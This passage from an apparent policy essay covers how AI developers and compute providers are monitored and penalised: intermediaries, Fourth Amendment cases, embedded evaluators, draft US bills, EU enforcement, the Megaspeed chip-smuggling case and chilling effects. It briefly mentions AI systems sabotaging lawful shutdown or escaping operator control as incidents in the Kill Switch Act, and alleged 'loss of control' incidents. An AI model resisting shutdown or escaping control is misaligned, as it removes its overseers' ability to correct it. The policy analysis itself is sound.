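States can often obtain companies' records, so the difference between what states and companies can see is smaller than it looks. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens and companies to assist the country's intelligence services when told to. A foreign customer who trusts a cloud company may therefore still have reason to distrust the company's government.

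A company can be more accountable than the state. Intelligence orders are usually secret, so a customer may never learn of one and have no chance to contest it. A company publishes its terms of service, and a customer who dislikes them can leave, although leaving helps little if only a few companies sell the service.

### Companies as intermediaries

Regulation usually involves a regulator that makes a rule and a target that has to follow it. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds an *intermediary*, which stands between them and may supply expertise, help the target comply, monitor it or build trust. Regulators use intermediaries because they lack something the intermediary has. For example, a compute provider meters a developer's rented chips every day and can switch them off at once, while the US Commerce Department can do neither.

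Heim and colleagues would give compute providers four roles. Providers would act as *securers* by protecting models and data from theft, and as *record keepers* by logging how much compute each customer used. They would act as *verifiers* by checking who their customers were and what kind of job they were running, and as *enforcers* by cutting off any customer who lacked a required licence or used more compute than regulators had approved.

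Providers have much more reason to take on some of these roles than others. Customers want good security and providers need records for billing, so a government would hardly need to require security or record-keeping. But verification costs money and annoys customers, and enforcement drives them away.

Suppose that a customer rents 4,000 H100s at $1.80 an hour. It pays about $63 million a year, of which the provider might keep 20%, or $12.6 million, as profit. If reporting the customer would cost the provider a year of that profit, and silence carries a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a purely self-interested provider would report only if:

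fine × 0.1 > $12.6 million

fine > $126 million

A $500,000 fine led American banks to start filing their reports in 1985. A provider also has a reputation to protect and employees who might expose it, so a fine smaller than $126 million would probably be enough, though a token fine would not.

An AI company has less money at stake when it decides whether to refer a chatbot user to the police, since one subscriber may pay only $20 a month. The conflict of interest is strongest when the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners. Heim and colleagues write that they then have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit from rapid progress. They suggest spot checks, a whistleblower scheme, licences for providers and perhaps limits on the partnerships themselves. Most of these remedies require the state to take back some of the work it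 delegated.

Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal point out in *Enriching the RIT framework* that it also matters who selects the intermediary. Compute providers are weak intermediaries in this respect because their customers select them, so a developer who wants to avoid questions can rent from whichever provider asks the fewest. Uniform legal duties reduce the advantage of being lax, but only in countries that impose them. A chipmaker that checks its own buyers, as Nvidia did with the Singapore company Megaspeed, has a similar conflict of interest. So does a chip supplier that must obtain a data centre's customer checks before it can complete a sale.

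Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of sending officials all their measurements. This protects honest customers' privacy but leaves the judgement to a company that may lose money by reporting. A fixed trigger, such as a number of chip-hours, gives the company less room to interpret the evidence in its own favour. Banks have to use both kinds of trigger, and that is probably best for compute as well.

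### When does a company's search count as the government's?

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to read private messages. But the amendment restrains only the government. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), a company took papers from a dismissed manager's office and gave them to the Justice Department, and the Supreme Court let the government keep and use them. An AI company therefore needs no warrant to scan conversations on its own initiative.

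The police may then look without a warrant at what the company has already seen, but not much further. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a parcel company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents, who needed no warrant to look at the powder. Appeals courts disagree about whether this rule applies when only software has examined a file. The Sixth Circuit ruled in 2020 that police could open files without a warrant after Google's software had matched them to known abuse images, although no employee had viewed them. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit required a warrant on similar facts. Evidence from an AI company is therefore safer to use in court if a person at the company read the conversation before reporting it.

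The Fourth Amendment can apply to a company's search when the law requires it. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that required railways to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and allowed them to do so in some other situations. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to both kinds of test. It covered the optional tests because the government had removed legal obstacles to them, made clear that it wanted them and claimed a right to the results. But the Court upheld both kinds without a warrant because their purpose was railway safety, not ordinary criminal investigation.

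These cases help explain why American providers must report child sexual abuse material but do not have to look for it. The Sixth Circuit held that the duty to report did not turn Google's voluntary scanning into a government search. If Congress required AI companies to scan every conversation for violent plans, a defendant could cite *Skinner* and argue that the company had acted for the state. A court might accept the scanning as a safety measure, but a search for evidence to give to the police looks much more like criminal investigation than a drug test after a train crash does. Compulsory monitoring could therefore make some prosecutions harder.

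A legally private organisation can also count as part of the state. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit treated the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit corporation, as a government entity or agent. Federal law had given the centre special powers and duties, so the Fourth Amendment applied when its staff opened a suspect's email.

Records of compute use probably have less protection than conversations with a chatbot. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no constitutional right to privacy in their account records, because they had shared the information with the bank. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited this reasoning by requiring a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location history, even though the phone company holds it. Records of chip-hours resemble bank records, while months of conversations may reveal more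 than a location history.

Providers have some Fourth Amendment rights of their own. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required hotels to show police their guest registers without a chance to contest the demand first. But many of the companies affected by the remote-access rule are foreign and operate abroad, where the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect them.

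### Auditors and embedded evaluators

An outside auditor neither makes the rules nor sells the developer its chips, so it avoids some of these conflicts. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. The 2025 text of AB 1405, a California bill, would require AI auditors to enrol in a state register. The only federal measure is the White House accord of September 2026, in which leading AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so the government cannot penalise a company that ignores it.

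Auditors have traditionally tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that these tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss faults in a company's procedures, such as a monitoring system that does not cover every internal use of a model. An *embedded evaluator* instead works inside the company, with access to models still in training.

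Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on 12 September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

METR staff began work at Anthropic in October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. Anthropic compares them, with some reservations, to those of the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms at length.

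| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves the staff in advance |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, legal advice, model architecture and a few other categories | Information it cannot share for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
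| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| If the evaluator objects | METR can say publicly that the redactions are excessive | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo also faces a restriction on publishing what it learns in conversation. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo about a problem, Apollo can publish that information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

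Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for such work exist yet.

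The criticism seems right, since the employees most likely to know of a problem may not be on a list that the company drew up. They may also be afraid to talk. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

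Even generous access is of limited use without enough people and time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher later said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the researchers themselves acknowledged these problems.

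An evaluator also cannot force a company to give it access. OpenAI could legally have turned all four organisations away. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over what he called 80 incidents of "loss of control". He can ask a court to order the company to hand over documents. But an evaluator may notice a problem during training, before the harm that leads to a lawsuit.

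### Who pays and who chooses?

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture is in tension with this principle. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's audit fees, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's success. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

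Goodfire's work for OpenAI is perhaps better described as consulting. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Such work may well make models safer, but outsiders should not treat it as an audit.

Some non-profits would pay for their own evaluations instead of charging the company, but the company would still decide whom to admit and on what terms. It may not readmit an evaluator that publishes a harsh report. These non-profits would also depend on donors, who may lose interest.

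Evidence from outside AI suggests that how monitors are paid matters a great deal. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. In an experiment, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) instead assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

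A government could do something similar for AI by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. The main difficulty is that very few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so even random assignments would be fairly predictable. The government could still have some of the auditors' work rechecked, which would also catch honest mistakes.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and periodically review developers and their models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it to the department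 within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

With that starting point, an evaluator that discovered a danger in the second week of a four-month assignment could apparently wait until the end to report it. Counting the deadline from the discovery would fix this.

The department would be the only federal agency that could suspend a model, and the report alone would not be enough to do so. The department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

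Anthropic had a recent reason to want such limits, because in June US export restrictions led it to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. A requirement to convince a judge would protect developers from an arbitrary or vindictive official. But Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it would also protect a developer whose model was dangerous. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, and would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

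Hashim's criticism of the evaluators' role seems even stronger. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Developers would choose among them, as customers choose among compute providers, and a ban on fees tied to results would not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor next time. The FRONTIER Act would license the outside bodies that assess the largest developers, which would at least let the government exclude a bad one.

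Bullock nevertheless called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it offered more than other leading developers had. Hashim also prefers its provisions on company security to those of the FRONTIER Act. After the leak, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of its draft that would override state laws because the wording was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

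### China's filing and real-name rules

China gives the state a more direct role. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under technical guidance from 2024, developers should test the model on two lists of questions, and it should refuse at least 95% of one list and no more than 5% of the other. Officials can inspect the service, and the company must then explain its training data and how the model works.

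Chinese rules on synthetic media make it hard for users to remain anonymous. Providers must verify users' identities, for example through a mobile number, which is registered to an identity document. If a provider finds someone using its service to break the law, it must act against the user, keep a record and report to the authorities.

Chinese companies still do most of the daily monitoring, so they too are intermediaries. But they have much less discretion than OpenAI over whom to report, and users have little prospect of challenging the state in court. The forbidden content includes political speech as well as dangerous instructions, so a company that obeys the state more closely does not necessarily serve the public better.

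China's AI service rules apply when a company offers a service to the public, regardless of how much compute it used for training. They do not cover models that a company develops and uses only internally. The Chinese state is therefore entitled to less information about internal models under these rules than California is under SB 53.

### An international monitor

A national regulator has little authority over a training run in another country. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify their own government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Compute providers would confirm that the developer had given notice before supplying enough chips for the training run. The providers would again be intermediaries, this time between states that may not trust one another.

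Heim and colleagues suggest a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore them risk losing easy access to the American banking system. Countries that refused to monitor compute could similarly lose access to advanced chips, but the threat would work only while the United States and its allies controlled the supply. Heim and colleagues also say the analogy is imperfect because most governments want to stop organised crime, but some may want to attract AI companies with lax rules, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes.

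*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a worldwide limit on training compute. It compares the system to income tax, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money and auditors look for evasion. Governments would set the limit, licences and devices inside the chips would block training runs above it, and inspectors would check afterwards. If a new model matched an older one with less compute, regulators could lower the limit. The system would rely less on companies' honesty, but much of the hardware does not exist yet, and the paper does not assume that governments are willing to adopt the proposal.

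The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no agreement on whether hardware could verify compliance between states. Expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". States may also refuse verification because information about the location and size of their data centres could help an enemy. The board's brief mentions that rival states could avoid exposing secrets by building and guarding neutral data centres together, but these would not account for chips that a government kept elsewhere.

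## What happens to those who break the rules?

Existing laws on AI monitoring mainly enforce disclosure, customer checks, and limits on where chips and computing power may go. A developer violates California's SB 53 if it fails to report an incident, publishes false statements about its risks, or does not follow its own safety framework. A data centre violates the remote-access rule if it gives Chinese customers remote access above the threshold without a licence. None of these rules limits how capable or dangerous a model may be, so a developer could build a very dangerous model, report it honestly, and still comply fully with SB 53.

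The EU comes closest to enforcing such a limit. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to request documents, evaluate models, order developers to reduce risks and fine them, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Act does not define what level of danger requires the Commission to act, so officials would have to make the case for acting on each model.

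US officials have rarely restricted a model itself. In one exception, export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models in June 2026 (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A 2025 US Senate bill would ban developers from releasing an advanced system unless they had taken part in a federal evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Developers that took part could apparently release the system whatever the evaluation found.

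### The available sanctions

| Legal source | Sanction | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; orders to correct, restrict or withdraw a model | Information requests; no known fine on a model developer |
| California SB 53 | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No known penalty |
| New York RAISE Act | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Not yet in force |
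| Illinois SB 315 | Civil penalties | No known penalty |
| US export law, civil | About $370,000 per violation or twice its value, whichever is greater | Fines in export cases generally |
| US export law, criminal | Fine of up to $1 million; up to 20 years in prison for individuals | 17 people charged with smuggling chips |
| US export law, access to goods | Licence refusal, loss of export privileges, Entity List | Megaspeed and six other companies listed in November 2026 |
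| A company's terms of service | Closed account or end of supply | Routine |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | Shutdown orders; up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for disobeying an order | Not law |

The €15 million alternative lets the Commission fine small developers more than 3% of their turnover. If a company has a turnover of €100 million, 3% is €3 million, but the maximum fine is €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover.

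Most US export controls involve strict liability, according to Mondaq, so officials can fine a company that did not know it was breaking the law. They usually refer only the worst cases for prosecution.

A private company's sanction is weaker when the customer can easily go elsewhere. A determined chatbot user can open another account after a ban, as Van Rootselaar did, but a cloud company cut off by Nvidia will struggle to find another supplier.

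### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies that earned at least $500 million from a covered system in the previous year to keep the technical ability to stop its inference, cut off users or shut it down. After a covered incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to take any of these steps.

Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown or escaping its operator's control, so the department could sometimes act before anyone was hurt.

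An order would take effect at once. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer, but the order would remain in force in the meantime. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Anthropic's draft bill would instead require the government to persuade a judge before suspending a model.

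Acting first seems right when a system is already causing harm. But a mistaken order could also do a lot of damage, since hospitals or power companies may depend on the same model. The bill requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing its shutdown rules, and it allows milder measures, such as slowing a system or switching to an older version.

Representative Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

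### Europe's first enforcement steps

The European Commission describes technical talks with developers as a "first tool of choice". Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks.

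Lawyers describe the requests differently. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports the title "Simple request for information". For some AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, the AI Act lists failure to comply with an information request as a ground for a fine, so a developer that did not answer would risk one.

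*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by 24 November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine against any developer of general-purpose models.

Campaigners wanted a firmer start. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, who thinks the first three to six months will influence enforcement for years. But the Commission faces American pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

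The Commission's corrective orders may be more effective than its fines. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine, which seems plausible for a company whose products all depend on one model.

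The American state laws have no known penalties to show yet either. The California attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI has not produced a judgment.

### Prosecutions for smuggling

US authorities have been more active against chip smugglers. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Commerce also claimed an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration. That figure covers export cases of every kind, so it is weak evidence about AI chip cases.

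The best-known case involves the server maker Super Micro. In March 2026, the US Department of Justice announced charges against the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Prosecutors allege that they had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and sent many of them to China in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

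Prosecutors say the defendants prepared for inspections by filling warehouses with thousands of non-working copies of the real servers. Security cameras recorded the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial numbers. An inspector who only reads serial numbers could easily miss this trick but would discover it by switching on a few servers.

The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The charges remain allegations, and one defendant was still a fugitive when the department announced the case. Super Micro was not a defendant and said it had cooperated (Singh, Freifeld and Nellis). The company had broken export rules before (Gerut, 2026).

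Smugglers may also break the laws of the countries their goods pass through. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would receive their servers. Officials believed the servers contained Nvidia chips and knew they had gone to Malaysia, but could not establish whether they stayed there, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. The men face up to 20 years in prison, according to AsiaOne's *Alleged fraud involving Nvidia chips*. Singapore does not enforce US export controls, so its case depends on the alleged lies to the suppliers.

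### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia equipment into Malaysia and served Chinese customers, including Alibaba. US officials suspected that some of the chips had gone on to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the same month.

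In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the Commerce investigators to ask about the case. He wrote that Jeff Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had authorised him to contact them, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*, which summarises a New York Times report. The investigators refused to meet him. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm* adds that they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject of the investigation.

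Kessler told the investigators to follow the regulations. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to suspend its work and took over the case in late 2025 as a criminal investigation. The reports do not establish that Nvidia caused the transfer or received favourable treatment. Nvidia says it contacts officials to provide information and seek guidance. Still, a supplier whose sales are part of an investigation should not be able to approach the investigators with their superior's apparent approval.

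The Commerce Department could have restricted Megaspeed without waiting for a criminal case. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce chairs a committee of several departments that decides whom to add to the Entity List. Other agencies had reportedly proposed adding Megaspeed, but Commerce did not act. Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but that reason is weak here because they had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive.

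Nvidia's private ban was not a full substitute for a government ban. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a report that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission.

Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticised the delay, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Earlier that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation "groundless". The timing suggests that public pressure mattered at least as much as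 new evidence.

According to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, the bureau justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" that the companies would divert chips. It did not have to prove that any chip had reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says inspections found no violations. The joint statement announced no criminal charges against Megaspeed, and no fine against it is publicly known.

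Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questions whether the listing has much effect. Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan, and the listing lacks the Footnote 4 designation, which extends the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods that use US technology. In Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, a bureau spokesperson replies that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it comes from.

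The bureau seems to have the better argument about advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate worldwide rule already covers them, and that the listing requires officials to refuse licences by default. The missing designation may still matter for weaker chips.

### When does a fine deter?

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected penalty is greater than what it gains by breaking the rule:

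chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose that a developer with a turnover of $50 billion could gain $100 million by skipping a required risk assessment and releasing a model early. The EU's maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion:

$100 million ÷ $1.5 billion ≈ 6.7%

The fine would deter the developer if it thought the chance of detection was above about 7%. A single penalty capped at $1 million would not deter it, because even if detection were certain, the penalty would be only 1% of the gain. SB 53's cap applies to each violation, so penalties can add up, but the developer would lose money only if it paid the maximum for more than 100 violations.

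The 7% figure applies only if the Commission imposes the maximum fine. If it imposed a tenth of that, or $150 million, the chance of detection would have to exceed 67%.

The Kill Switch Act's daily penalties have a similar weakness. The developer in this example earns about $137 million a day. If more than $20 million of that came from the model it had to shut down, the company would lose less by paying the penalty than by obeying the order. However, the bill lets the department refer such a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to compel the company to obey.

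US civil penalties for export violations rise with the value of the deal. If a smuggler makes a 20% profit and faces a fine of twice the value of the goods, a 10% chance of detection cancels the expected gain. But a shell company may have no money left by the time officials fine it.

### Costs other than fines

Super Micro's shares fell sharply after the March 2026 charges, although prosecutors had not charged the company itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling, Departs Board* (2026). Losing access to chips can hurt a company more than a fall in its share price. A cloud company that cannot replace its chips will eventually lose its customers, and that probably matters more to it than the profit from any one illegal deal.

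Criminal liability gives individuals a stronger reason to follow the rules than company fines do. Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, and the manager who broke the rule may keep his bonus, but he would have to serve a prison sentence himself.

These consequences probably deter smugglers and small cloud companies more than they deter the largest AI developers. A leading developer has few close competitors, so it may lose few customers if it reports an incident late. The US government would also be reluctant to deny chips to one of the country's most important technology companies.

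### How likely is detection?

Nobody knows the chance of detection, because nobody knows how many violations remain undiscovered. The Megaspeed case shows that officials may take years to act on a suspicion. Diplomacy can delay them further. Commerce added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and November 2026, and The Korea Times reports that the United States had held off listing the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

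Investigators also depend on other countries' records. Singapore asked the United States for information about Megaspeed, but "not all of it was forthcoming", Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Singapore does not have full information about where the chips ended up. The two governments are working on a way to share what they know.

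Officials can discover more violations by rewarding companies that confess. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats voluntary self-disclosure as a reason to reduce a penalty, and the Kill Switch Act would require the department to consider it too. But if confessing halves the fine, a company that cares only about the fine will confess only if it thinks its chance of being caught is above 50%. If that chance is 7%, the discount would have to exceed 93% for confession to lower the expected fine.

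A company may confess for other reasons, such as protecting its executives from prosecution. Its business partners may also give investigators information about it. The Legal 500 warns that investigators may check a supplier's records of a company's purchases before they contact the company, much as they asked Nvidia about Megaspeed.

### Whistleblowers

Employees know things that satellites and power meters can't detect, such as whether a safety test took place. Suppose each employee who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. With seven such employees, the chance that at least one reports it is about 7% (1 − 0.99⁷), just enough for the EU's maximum fine to deter the developer in the example. With 100 employees, it is about 63%. A large training run is harder to keep secret than a single false statement because it involves many people.

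An anonymous tip-off started Singapore's investigation into the server sales. The EU's AI Office has an online inbox where employees and contractors can report a model developer anonymously and then answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security. Members of the public must identify themselves to use the ordinary complaints form, which does not cover the main duties of general-purpose model developers. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain about those duties through a separate channel.

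California's SB 53 protects employees from retaliation if they work on the most serious safety risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to a House committee in May 2025. Broadband Breakfast reported in November 2026 that the committee had not yet held a markup, the session where members amend and vote on a bill.

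Anonymity alone may not protect an employee, because a report about a small team's work can reveal who wrote it. The dispute over whether OpenAI dismissed staff in October for how they communicated with outside evaluators may also discourage their colleagues from speaking up.

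## Does being monitored change how users and developers behave?

Monitoring can affect people who would never break a rule, as well as those whom penalties are meant to deter. A patient may stop asking a chatbot about her medication because someone might read the question. A developer may write longer documents for a regulator and spend less time testing its model. Scholars studied such effects long before chatbots existed, and two of their books lead to predictions about AI monitoring that researchers could test.

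### Two theories of being watched

In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault discusses the panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Its cells form a ring around a central tower. Each cell is lit from behind so that a guard in the tower can see the prisoner, but blinds hide the guard, so the prisoners never know whether they are being watched. The prison would work almost as well with nobody in the tower because, Foucault argues, the prisoners begin to supervise themselves, and each "becomes the principle of his own subjection".

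Foucault also describes the *examination*, which he finds in schools, hospitals and armies. An authority tests each person and keeps a record of the result. With enough records, it can work out what is ordinary and correct the people who fall short. *Normalisation* is the process by which monitored people come to treat the monitor's standard as ordinary and correct themselves to fit it.

Normalisation has a wider effect than fear because it also changes what people do when they aren't being monitored. Someone who avoids a topic only because the police may read the conversation may return to it on a private computer. If she has absorbed the monitor's standard, she avoids the topic there too, because she now thinks it improper.

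The British accounting scholar Michael Power wrote *The Audit Society* (1997) after audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of the British public sector. Auditors cannot watch everything an organisation does, so they tend to check its internal controls, for example by asking whether a procedure exists and whether records show that staff followed it. Power argues that organisations respond by producing things an auditor can check.

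He describes two ways this can go wrong. In *decoupling*, a few specialists deal with the auditors while everyone else works as before. In *colonisation*, the audit changes the work itself, and staff start to value whatever they can document. In both cases the public may feel reassured without learning much about the quality of the work.

| Theory | Prediction for AI | What would count against it |
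|---|---|---|
| Foucault, applied to users | Users avoid some lawful topics with monitored chatbots, and eventually with private ones too | Users keep raising the topics, or simply move them to a private system |
| Foucault, applied to developers | Developers adopt the regulator's standard and apply it to models the law does not cover | Developers meet the standard only where the law requires it |
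| Power, applied to developers | Safety documents improve while the models become no safer | Audited developers have fewer serious incidents than similar developers without audits |

### Searches after the Snowden disclosures

A *chilling effect* occurs when people give up lawful speech or activity because they think they may be watched. It is hard to measure because there is no record of the questions people decided not to ask. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the agency's secret surveillance of the internet. This gave researchers an unusual chance to compare what people read online before and after the news.

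Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted visits between January 2012 and August 2014 to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb". Average monthly views fell by about 19%, from 2.78 million before the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance to 2.25 million afterwards.

A comparison of averages can mislead if readership was already rising or falling, so Penney also used an *interrupted time series*, which estimates the trend before an event and then looks for a break:

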